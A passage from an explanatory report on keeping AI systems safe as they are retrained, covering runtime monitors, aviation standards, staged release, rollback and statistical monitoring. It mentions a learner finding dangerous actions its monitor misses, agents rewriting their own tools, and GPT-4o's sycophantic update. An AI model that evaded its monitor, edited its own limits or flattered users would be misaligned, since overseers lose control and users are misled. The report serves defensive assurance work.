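A narrow product built on a language model is easier to manage. If the hospital bought a tool that drafts X-ray reports, a plan could let the provider revise the tool's instructions and test each revision on a fresh set of reports. But the company that supplies the underlying model might withdraw it and offer a successor that didn't exist when the provider wrote the plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan doesn't permit unrestricted model replacement. The provider could list replacement as a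 planned change but could say little about the new model beyond the tests it would have to pass.

Some systems can change without a new release. Freyer and colleagues give the example of agents that search databases such as PubMed, a catalogue of medical research. An agent's answers can change when someone adds an article to the database, even if the provider has changed nothing. A list of planned updates does not trigger testing for such changes.

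## Design principles that limit what a learning system can do

Runtime assurance checks each action, so it still works when nobody has noticed that the system has changed. A simple, verified monitor watches a complex component and hands control to a safe fallback when necessary. The monitor applies the same rule even if the component has new weights, a new prompt or a longer memory.

### How runtime assurance works

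Many versions follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance but not the advanced controller, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, so that controller can be one that learns. Control then works in four steps:

1. The learning component proposes an action.
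2. The monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. If that state lies in a defined safe region, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it doesn't, the fallback acts instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives this rule as a formula. If *x* is the current state, φ(*x*, *u*) is the predicted state after action *u*, and *C* is the safe region, then:

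action taken = *u*, if φ(*x*, *u*) is in *C*; otherwise, the fallback's action

Suppose the hospital has a delivery robot whose provider retrains its driving software every month. The robot is heading for a wall at 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second.

When the robot is 1.25 metres from the wall, the software proposes keeping the same speed. That would leave 1.05 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the monitor allows it. The software then proposes keeping the same speed again. That would leave only 0.85 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the monitor applies the brakes and the robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

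The safe region is the set of states from which the brakes can still stop the robot before it hits the wall, which is smaller than the set of states in which it hasn't hit anything. Every action the monitor allows keeps the robot in this region, and so does braking. If the robot starts there, it will never hit the wall, whatever the software proposes. The proof depends on the robot's speed, brakes and distance from the wall, but not on the software's weights, so it still holds after every retraining.

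Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the same argument for aircraft. A learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is supposed to prevent that behavior from affecting safety.

### The ASTM standard for drones

ASTM International, an American standards body, turned this design into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before they reach the monitor, and a switch that always passes on commands from exactly one source. The standard allows providers to upgrade the complex function after certification, and one stated aim is to minimise the resulting changes to the certification.

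Under the standard, the monitor acts when the aircraft crosses an inner threshold, and the whole system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer bounds. The gap between the two must leave enough time for the monitor to detect the problem and switch to the fallback, and for the fallback to take effect. If the hospital robot took an extra tenth of a second to switch to its brakes, it would travel another 20 centimetres and hit the wall, so the monitor would have to act sooner.

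The guarantee applies within a defined range of conditions, which ASTM calls coverage. This range includes all conditions in which at least one fallback is known to work and at least one monitor can detect trouble. The designer works out the range, and the standard requires designers to make sure the system operates only within it.

ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function, and asks them to keep false alarms acceptably rare. A robot that braked for a false alarm every few metres would be safe but would get little done.

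The standard's main example is a ground collision avoidance system of the kind the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters. The system takes control from the pilot when a crash is imminent, steers away from the ground and then hands control back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the F-16's fallback as a preset roll followed by a pull upward. The unassured component in this example is the pilot. Performance varies between pilots and from day to day, but the system can detect that the aircraft is too close to the ground without a model of the pilot.

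A good fallback can be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation that use no information about the inside of either controller. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. A provider could therefore update the fallback as well as the learner, as long as the checks remain sound.

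### When the monitor makes mistakes

Real monitors aren't always as reliable as the robot's stopping rule. Suppose a monitor misses at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe proposals, and the fallback always works. The chance that a proposal does harm is the chance that it's unsafe multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses it. If 1% of proposals are unsafe, at most one in a million does harm. Even if an update makes every proposal unsafe, at most 1 in 10,000 does harm.

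Under this limit, a system that acts more often can also cause harm more often. A controller that makes ten proposals a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1% of them are unsafe, the limit allows one harmful action about every 28 hours, and if all of them are unsafe, it allows 3.6 an hour.

The limit also depends on how reliable the fallback is. If the fallback fails once in every 1,000 uses and every proposal is unsafe, the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and most of that risk comes from the fallback.

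All of this assumes that the monitor's miss rate will be the same for every future learner. But a miss rate is an average over the unsafe proposals that a particular learner tends to make. Imagine a monitor that misses 1 in 100,000 obvious dangers and 1 in 10 subtle ones:

| | Old learner | New learner |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of unsafe proposals that are subtle | 0.09% | 50% |
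| Monitor's overall miss rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Harmful actions per million proposals | 1 | 50 |

The new learner makes only a tenth as many unsafe proposals, yet it does 50 times as much harm.

Retraining can easily cause such a shift. If the provider penalises the learner every time the monitor intervenes, the learner can improve its score by avoiding danger or by finding dangerous actions that the monitor doesn't recognise. An attacker who can study the monitor will look for the same actions. Keeping the monitor's decisions out of the training data removes one cause, but ordinary changes in that data can still cause a shift.

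The stopping rule avoids this problem because it covers every possible proposal, so it doesn't depend on an average that could change. Where nobody can prove such a rule, the provider has to measure the miss rate again for each new learner. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 unsafe proposals without a miss. The provider can generate these proposals artificially, but they may not resemble the next learner's.

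A rule proven to hold through retraining can still fail if the proof's assumptions about the world are wrong. If a wet floor makes the brakes half as effective, the robot that was supposed to stop 5 centimetres from the wall will hit it at about 1.4 metres per second.

### Aviation's experience with learning in flight

Aviation engineers have worked on adaptive controllers since the 1950s. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines a fatal crash involving an early version. In November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. Its controller adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it responded to errors. After the aircraft came out of a spin, the controller began to oscillate and failed to reduce the gain as the air grew denser. Other problems had caused the spin, so the controller was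 only one of the causes of the crash.

NASA later tested a neural network that learned in flight on a modified F-15. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report on flights that simulated a jam in one of the aircraft's stabilators, the movable surfaces on its tail. With learning switched on, the aircraft's response in pitch generally improved, but the pilot's corrections tended to set off a rolling oscillation. The aircraft could also return to its conventional controller, an option that an airliner with a truly jammed tail might not have.

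By 2008, nobody had deployed an adaptive flight controller commercially, and Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, blames the certification process. Aircraft instead used gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate the controller's settings in advance for different flight conditions. The settings change during flight, but engineers can examine the whole schedule beforehand.

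*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), explains that civil certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it enters service, but a controller that learns in flight acquires some of its behaviour afterwards. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, writes that traditional standards work well in conservative fields because they contain the lessons of earlier systems. A field that changes faster than its standards can't rely on them in the same way.

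Runtime assurance does not fully solve this problem, because its certified fallback was designed for an undamaged aircraft, and a major reason to want a controller that learns in flight is to save a damaged one. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, describes the Simplex monitor as a guardrail that must be removed when the aircraft is damaged. Something must then decide whether the damage is severe enough to remove it. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and believes pilots would never use a manual one.

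### The current position in aviation

The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft excludes learning in operation. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies behind many aviation standards, are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't adapt afterwards. The slides present the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk.

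The draft also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades components by how bad a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and the first edition covers nothing above C. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not, so a retrained version would presumably need its own qualification.

The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

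EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says in its 2024 concept paper that it will initially accept learned components in aircraft only at assurance level C or below if they learned from labelled data, and only at level D if they learned from unlabelled data. It also rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. Aviation practice can otherwise allow such reductions where independent parts protect against each other's failures, so this seems to limit how far developers could use a built-in monitor to justify weaker evidence about the model.

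EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

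In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new edition of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then lock it, so including reinforcement learning doesn't mean accepting learning in flight.

Aviation therefore has two approaches to untrusted learning. ARP6983 requires evidence about the model itself, so the model must stay fixed, while ASTM's drone standard lets the model change because it requires evidence about the system around it.

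### Limits on the learning process

A provider can also restrict what the system may learn, most simply by capping how far each parameter can move. In the toy model from earlier, the score was 3*a* − 2*b*, and the lowest score for one patient under small variations in the image was 0.5. If each of the two weights can move by up to *c*, the lowest possible score is 0.5 − *c*, so any cap below 0.5 guarantees that the model will keep marking that patient.

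The cap has to apply to the total distance from the original weights. A cap of 0.2 per update would allow three updates that each move both weights by 0.2, which together can produce 2.4*a* − 2.6*b*, the version that could miss the patient.

In a large network, the size of a change to the weights doesn't reliably predict its effect. The research on fine-tuning suggests that changing a small part of a language model can remove much of its safety behaviour. It's often better to limit the system's output than the changes to its weights. For example, an adaptive flight controller could add a correction of at most 2 degrees to the conventional controller's command for a control surface. Engineers can then analyse the worst correction, regardless of how the network produces it. But a limit low enough to keep the corrections harmless may also be too low for them to help when a tail surface jams.

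Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, limit results instead. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues introduced them in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user defines a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a small probability δ. The algorithm *a*, given random training data *D*, must then satisfy:

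Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 5%, at most 5% of possible training sets would lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable model. A typical Seldonian algorithm works like this:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on *g* that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
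4. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tested Seldonian algorithms on records of about 43,000 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between these errors within a limit the user had set. The team also simulated an insulin pump and required that a new dosing policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

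For the hospital's classifier, *g* could be 85% minus recall, which is positive when recall is too low. With 120 tuberculosis patients in the safety test and δ at 5%, an exact calculation allows 11 missed patients, as in the change plan described earlier. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose formula that many such algorithms can use, allows only 4. A classifier with a true recall of 92% would pass the exact test about 75% of the time but the Hoeffding test only about 3% of the time, so a provider using Hoeffding's inequality would get "no solution found" almost every month.

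As with other statistical tests, the guarantee requires safety data that are independent of the data used to choose the model, represent future patients, and have correct labels. A new scanner or a feedback loop through the radiologists' records can violate the last two conditions. The guarantee also applies to only one run at a time, so a provider that retrains every month needs an error budget across all its runs. Someone must also define *g*, which, like any other metric, can omit a group such as children.

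Seldonian algorithms are therefore similar to a release test. Their advantage is that the test is part of the training procedure, so nobody can skip it or dispute the result. But when the algorithm returns "no solution found", the hospital is left with whatever it was using before, which may be getting worse.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, and the most obvious backup is a second system. If two classifiers each miss 8% of tuberculosis patients and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same patient in only 0.64% of cases.

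The two classifiers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others. Suppose 10% of patients show only faint signs of the disease, and each classifier misses 62% of these patients and 2% of the rest, or 8% overall. Both classifiers then miss about 3.9% of all patients, about six times the 0.64% expected if their mistakes were independent. This happens even if the classifiers have nothing in common except a higher error rate on the same patients.

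*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 ordinary programs written separately to the same specification. Each program ran on a million test cases. Most failed very rarely, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict.

Language models have the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A provider that uses one language model to monitor another should probably measure how many of the other model's errors the monitor catches before relying on it.

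Updates can make this worse over time. Two classifiers from different companies may make different mistakes at first, but if both companies retrain on the hospital's records, both classifiers learn from the same patients whom radiologists wrongly recorded as healthy. If one classifier labels training data for the other, their mistakes will converge even faster. A certificate that relied on their independence would become invalid, although each classifier might still pass its own test.

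Diversity protects better when the parts work in different ways. ASTM's standard suggests monitors that use dissimilar methods and inputs. The robot could have a learned camera system for steering and a simple laser rangefinder for the stopping rule. Retraining the camera system wouldn't change the rangefinder, though both might miss a glass door.

A second system also adds false alarms. If the hospital prioritizes every X-ray that either classifier flags, and each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, up to 10% of healthy patients are prioritized.

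### Where these principles work poorly

The stopping rule works because a few measurements determine whether the robot can avoid the wall. Nothing comparable exists for the X-ray classifier. To check whether it was right to leave an image unmarked, the monitor would have to diagnose tuberculosis, which would make it a second classifier that needed its own tests. The hospital can run simpler checks, such as whether an image comes from a known scanner or whether the share of marked images has suddenly changed. These catch some failures but don't limit how many patients the classifier misses.

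Even when a safe region is easy to define, it may cover only part of what matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. The hospital's robot could obey the stopping rule and still run out of power in a corridor while carrying urgently needed blood.

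Other systems lack a safe fallback. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a robot usually can. In the hospital, the fallback is for radiologists to read X-rays in order of arrival, which delays treatment for the sickest patients and requires enough radiologists who are still used to working that way. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and says a workable human role needs training, alerting, override and recovery, among other things. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

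Open-ended language tasks are difficult to make safe with a monitor and a fallback. The same sentence about a drug dose can be correct for an adult and dangerous for a child, so a monitor that checks only the sentence can't tell whether it's safe. The usual fallback is a refusal, which is harmful if someone is asking what to do about an overdose.

Runtime limits do work for a language model whose actions pass through a narrow channel. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds could have run behind a fixed rule allowing refunds only for returned goods and only up to the purchase price. The rule would hold whatever the agent stored in its memory, as long as the agent couldn't edit the rule. This isn't guaranteed, since some agents rewrite their own tools. The rule also wouldn't stop the agent from being rude or from approving every refund that was technically allowed.

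Some harm isn't visible in any single action. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, many of its replies might have looked merely friendly on their own. A monitor checking them one at a time would have found little to flag, because the problem was how often the model flattered people and what it encouraged particular people to do.

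## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A problem that can't be seen in any single output can still show up in overall rates, such as how often a model agrees with its users or what share of X-rays a classifier marks. Providers can release an update in stages and compare these rates between versions while the new one still reaches few people.

### One update, from candidate to full release

Suppose ten hospitals use version 5 of the X-ray classifier, and version 6 has just passed its tests. Together the hospitals see 10,000 patients a month, 200 of whom have tuberculosis.

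The provider first freezes version 6. It stores the weights with everything else that affects the result, including the code that prepares the images, the cut-off for marking them, the training data and the test results. If version 6 comes with new image-preparation code and the provider archives only the weights, nobody can later reproduce what the hospitals were running. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, calls for this kind of careful configuration control in systems that learn. For an agent, the record also has to cover its instructions, tools, memory and underlying model, which another company may change or withdraw.

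Version 6 then runs in shadow mode for two weeks, meaning that it processes every X-ray but radiologists see only version 5's results. This reveals crashes, slow responses and images that version 6 can't open. Radiologists can also examine the cases on which the two versions disagree.

Because nobody acts on the background results, this stage can't reveal error amplification. It is even less informative for agents, since each step depends on what happened after the last one. If the new version of an email assistant would have asked a customer a different question, nobody knows how the customer would have answered. If the provider forgets to disconnect the background agent's tools, the agent may actually send the email.

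Next, version 6 handles a random 5% of patients, or about 500 a month, in what engineers call a canary release. Patients are chosen at random because if one hospital got version 6 and the others didn't, any difference in results might come from that hospital's patients. The drawback is that radiologists everywhere have to work with two versions at once.

If recall has fallen from 92% to 82%, a full release would miss 20 more patients a month, while a 5% release would miss only one more. But a month of data from the smaller release is unlikely to reveal the fall, because it includes only about 10 patients with tuberculosis, of whom version 5 would miss 0.8 on average and version 6 would miss 1.8. Changes in common results are much easier to detect. If version 6 marks 14% of X-rays instead of 7%, it marks about 70 of the 500 instead of 35.

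The provider then extends the release to 25% of patients and finally to all of them. Some problems appear only then, because they depend on how many people use the new version. For example, a shortcut suggested by a navigation app jams only if the app sends everyone down it. Each stage must also last long enough for problems to become measurable. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to everyone within two days and recognised the problem two days later.

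### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback puts the previous version back into service. The provider must have kept that version in working order, and someone must have the authority to order the switch. Agreeing before release on the conditions for a rollback, perhaps in an approved change plan, helps avoid arguments during an emergency.

The previous version may no longer be safe to return to. If the hospitals have bought scanners that only version 6 can handle, reverting to version 5 brings back the problem that the update solved. The provider then needs another fallback, such as having radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) notes that Canada's directive on automated decisions in government requires contingency plans or backup systems for when a system is unavailable.

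A rollback also doesn't undo what the new version did. Some patients version 6 missed may have gone home and infected others. An agent may have sent emails, paid invoices or deleted files. The hospitals' records may list some sick patients as healthy, and version 7 will learn from those records unless the provider can tell which version handled each case.

Restoring an agent's old weights but keeping the notes that the new version wrote to memory creates a combination that nobody has tested. Restoring an old copy of the memory too avoids this, but deletes everything that users have stored since.

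Providers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops at NIST, the US standards institute, called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Holding back an irreversible action is safer than relying on rollback. During its trial period, a new version of an agent could prepare payments for a person to send. This slows the agent, but only until the provider has enough evidence to trust the new version.

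### Statistics that stay valid under daily checks

To decide when to roll back, the provider has to distinguish a real decline from random variation. An ordinary statistical test designed for a 5% false alarm rate achieves it if the provider runs the test once, on a number of cases chosen in advance. If the provider runs it every day and acts on the first alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm rises with each test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose true average never changed. When they set an ordinary method to a 10% error rate and rechecked it as data arrived, the share of simulations with a false alarm quickly rose above 10%.

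One solution works like a bet. The provider wants to know whether the error rate is still at most 5%, and is worried that it has risen to 10%. An error is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, and a correct answer is slightly less likely (0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947). The test follows from these two ratios:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each error, double the score.
3. After each correct case, multiply the score by 0.947.
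4. Sound the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, however long the game lasts. The provider can therefore check the score after every case with at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm.

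At a true error rate of 10%, the score tends to grow. After 100 cases with 10 errors it is about 7.9, and it typically reaches 20 after about 145 labelled cases. The delay depends heavily on the size of the decline:

| True error rate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | At most a 5% chance that the alarm ever sounds |
| 6% | At most a 21% chance that it ever sounds |
| 8% | Alarm after about 525 labelled cases |
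| 10% | Alarm after about 145 |
| 20% | Alarm after about 31 |

The figures for 8% and above are the logarithm of 20 divided by the average growth per case in the logarithm of the score, and the actual delay may be shorter or longer by chance. The result for 6% shows that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove the error rate is below 5%. The provider could bet on a smaller decline, but would then take longer to detect a large one.

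A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases at a 5% error rate, the score has typically shrunk to less than a millionth. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the score takes about 950 cases to reach 20. To shorten this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and sounding the alarm when any test reaches its limit. But running many tests produces more false alarms. A limit of 20 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 cases apart on average. Raising the limit to 10,000 raises that guaranteed average to 10,000 cases, and detecting a rise to 10% then takes about 450 cases.

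Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method uses a labelled sample to calculate the highest plausible error rate before release. It also calculates the lowest plausible error rate since release, using a bound that remains valid under continuous checking. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible rate since release exceeds the highest plausible rate before release by more than a tolerance the provider has chosen. The provider doesn't have to specify what error rate would be bad.

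An alarm based on drops in accuracy ignores harmless changes in the data. In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on altered ones, with a tolerated drop in accuracy of ten percentage points. Several alterations that were obvious to the eye hardly affected accuracy. Only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though people would probably find that change the easiest to cope with. An alarm based on how unusual the images looked could have flagged the wrong changes.

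The method allows the data to keep changing, but in that case it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If a classifier has a 5% error rate for ten months and a 15% error rate after that, the average takes another ten months to reach 10%. A provider that wants to catch late declines should restart the average regularly and allow for the extra false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a method for detecting such changes, with a shorter expected delay for more harmful changes.

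### Late labels, altered outcomes and rare failures

All of these methods require labelled cases, which are often scarce. If radiologists read a random 5% of the ten hospitals' X-rays without seeing the classifier's results, they label 500 a month, so labelling 145 cases takes about nine days. At one hospital, it would take about three months. During the 5% release of version 6, sampling at the same rate would provide only 25 labelled cases a month from that version, so radiologists should read far more of its cases, ideally all 500.

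Missed tuberculosis takes much longer to detect. A similar test of whether the classifier misses at most 8% of sick patients, rather than 16%, needs about 87 of them. The blind sample from all ten hospitals includes about 10 sick patients a month, so the alarm would typically sound after almost nine months.

Labels can also arrive in a misleading order. If doctors confirm tuberculosis within days in patients the classifier flagged, but discover the cases it missed only when those patients return months later, recent recall will always look too high. The provider should wait until nearly all the results for a given week are in before counting any of them, although this delays every alarm.

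In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate a deployed model's error rate by supplementing a small number of true labels with labels from another AI system. Suppose the deployed model classifies 10,000 X-rays, and its error rate is 6% when checked against the other system's labels. Radiologists also label 500 X-rays. On those, the classifier's error rate is 9% by the radiologists' labels but only 5% by the AI labels. The AI labels understate the error rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the X-rays is 10%.

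The limit on false alarms holds even if the AI labels are poor, but poor labels make the estimate less precise and so can delay detection. Methods that use no true labels need assumptions about how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues consider those assumptions difficult to validate. A provider should probably pay for at least a few true labels.

More labels don't help if acting on a prediction changes the outcome, as when a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. Staged release partly solves this problem if the provider assigns patients to versions at random and compares how they fare under each, for example how soon the sick ones start treatment. This comparison shows which version serves patients better even if neither version's measured accuracy can be trusted. After full release there is no comparison group,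 unless the provider keeps some patients on a version it believes is worse.

Providers usually monitor several metrics, and Shen and colleagues warn that the resulting false alarms can overwhelm engineers. If 40 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87%. The provider can bring this overall chance back to 5% by raising the alarm limit for each metric from 20 to 800. Detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 10% then takes about 324 labelled cases instead of 145, which seems a reasonable increase. Raising the limit doesn't help with problems that no metric covers.

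User complaints can reveal some of those problems, but they are a biased sample. A participant in NIST's workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Flattery is particularly hard to detect this way because the people it affects may be pleased.

Rare failures can go undetected at every stage. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 X-rays has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in a month-long release to 500 patients. Even in the first month of full release, the chance is only 63%. If one such failure could be catastrophic, the provider needs a limit that prevents the harmful action, rather than relying on counting failures after release.

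### Permissions that widen as evidence grows

Staged release usually means increasing the number of users in steps. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes expanding what a system may do and where. The certificate is a list of permitted pairs of use and context, which regulators and designers revise as they learn more. The hospital's list might start with sorting adults' X-rays from two known scanners, then add a third scanner, and later children's X-rays.

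Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory and uses mathematical models of the system, sometimes before anyone has built it. In transitional testing, engineers put the system in difficult real conditions, under close control, to find where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the permitted pairs, with less supervision as evidence accumulates. A system can also return to an earlier stage.

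One example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. The designers first assume that the chance of losing the connection equals the chance of regaining it. Under that assumption, the model gives a probability of at least about 93% that the drone delivers its package without landing on the robot. If real flights show that the two chances differ, the designers recalculate with the model. They might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15%, which could include suburbs but exclude city centres. They could also make city flights possible by letting the drone land on rooftops, where the robot can't go, though the drone might wait there for a long time.

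Bakirtzis and colleagues compare staged release to drug approval, in which the FDA first allows limited use under careful oversight and then broader use. The comparison is imperfect because a drug's formula stays the same while evidence accumulates. If a provider retrains an X-ray classifier every month, evidence from adults' X-rays in January may not apply to the version that reads children's X-rays in June.

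*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests that after a change, engineers need only test what has changed and run a form of regression testing to check that nothing else has broken. This works well for replacing a drone's radio, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so most of the testing would have to be regression testing. A list of permitted uses still gives a regulator more options than a single certificate. If a new version of an X-ray system does badly on children's X-rays, the regulator can withdraw permission for that use and leave the rest in place. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) extends the approach to robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, combining approvals for specific contexts with real-time monitoring.

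### When general-purpose models need a new evaluation

Nobody can list every permitted use of a general-purpose language model, so rules for these models instead specify which events require the developer to re-evaluate the model.

The main European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers of the most capable models can choose to follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Those who sign it must write a safety framework that states what will trigger an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

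Under the code, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin outlines it, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points during development and make a full assessment of systemic risks before release. They repeat the full assessment before updating the model report they give to regulators. Triggers for an update include a material change in the model's capabilities, for example through further training or new tools. According to another law firm, BCLP, the code also addresses gradual change by calling for a reassessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is doubt about the framework or the developer's adherence to it.

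Developers have set different triggers for evaluating their models. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy that year used a fourfold increase or six months of such progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework relied more on events, such as a new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability from a smaller update. These companies revise their policies often, so the triggers are examples rather than lasting commitments.

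A numerical trigger is easy for outsiders to check, but it can miss changes that take little computing power. Cursor, for example, could release hundreds of versions between two evaluations six months apart. An event trigger such as "material change" can cover new tools and memory as well as training, but the developer has to decide what counts as material. Similarly, a provider under the AI Act has to judge whether its own modification is substantial.

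Both kinds of trigger have focused on dangerous capabilities. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more flattering without making it much more capable, so a capability trigger would probably not have caught it. The Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to decide which models need the most rigorous and costly evaluations. This could catch a model whose behaviour worsens while its capabilities stay the same, if a benchmark measures that behaviour.

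The evidence can also expire when the model hasn't changed. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents a proof in the tradition of Kurt Gödel. NIST, where Vassilev works, says the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from attackers who adapt to it, and takes this as support for continuous monitoring and updating. A newly discovered attack should therefore trigger an evaluation, just as a new version does. Each repair to the guardrails is also an update that needs testing, because it can block harmless requests or open a new weakness.

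How often to evaluate remains unsettled. Rao and colleagues drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants in all. The open questions they list include how often to monitor, what the criteria for re-evaluation should be, who should do the monitoring, and who should fix the problems found. The ISO/IEC draft leaves the testing interval to the provider's risk assessment.

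NIST has since turned to what happens after an alarm. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended its workshop on managing "super intelligence" (SI) incidents, including harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. US federal agencies now use that term for AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report lists monitoring, evidence collection and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for further work. Clearer responsibilities are the most urgent of these for the hospital, because the provider may have the previous version ready while only the radiologists can see that the new one is failing.

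## Design principles against tests: the arguments, the record and combined approaches

Monitoring and rollback limit the damage once a bad version is in use. A standard also has to specify what a provider must show before release, and how far design rules can replace testing each new version.

### The case for tests

Nobody can judge how well a trained model works by looking at how its developers built it. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line with a goal in mind, but machine learning adjusts millions or billions of numbers automatically. Nessler and colleagues point out that a model may get three or four images right and fail on another that lies between them. They conclude that developers have to measure reliability on random cases, just as drug companies test drugs in randomised trials.

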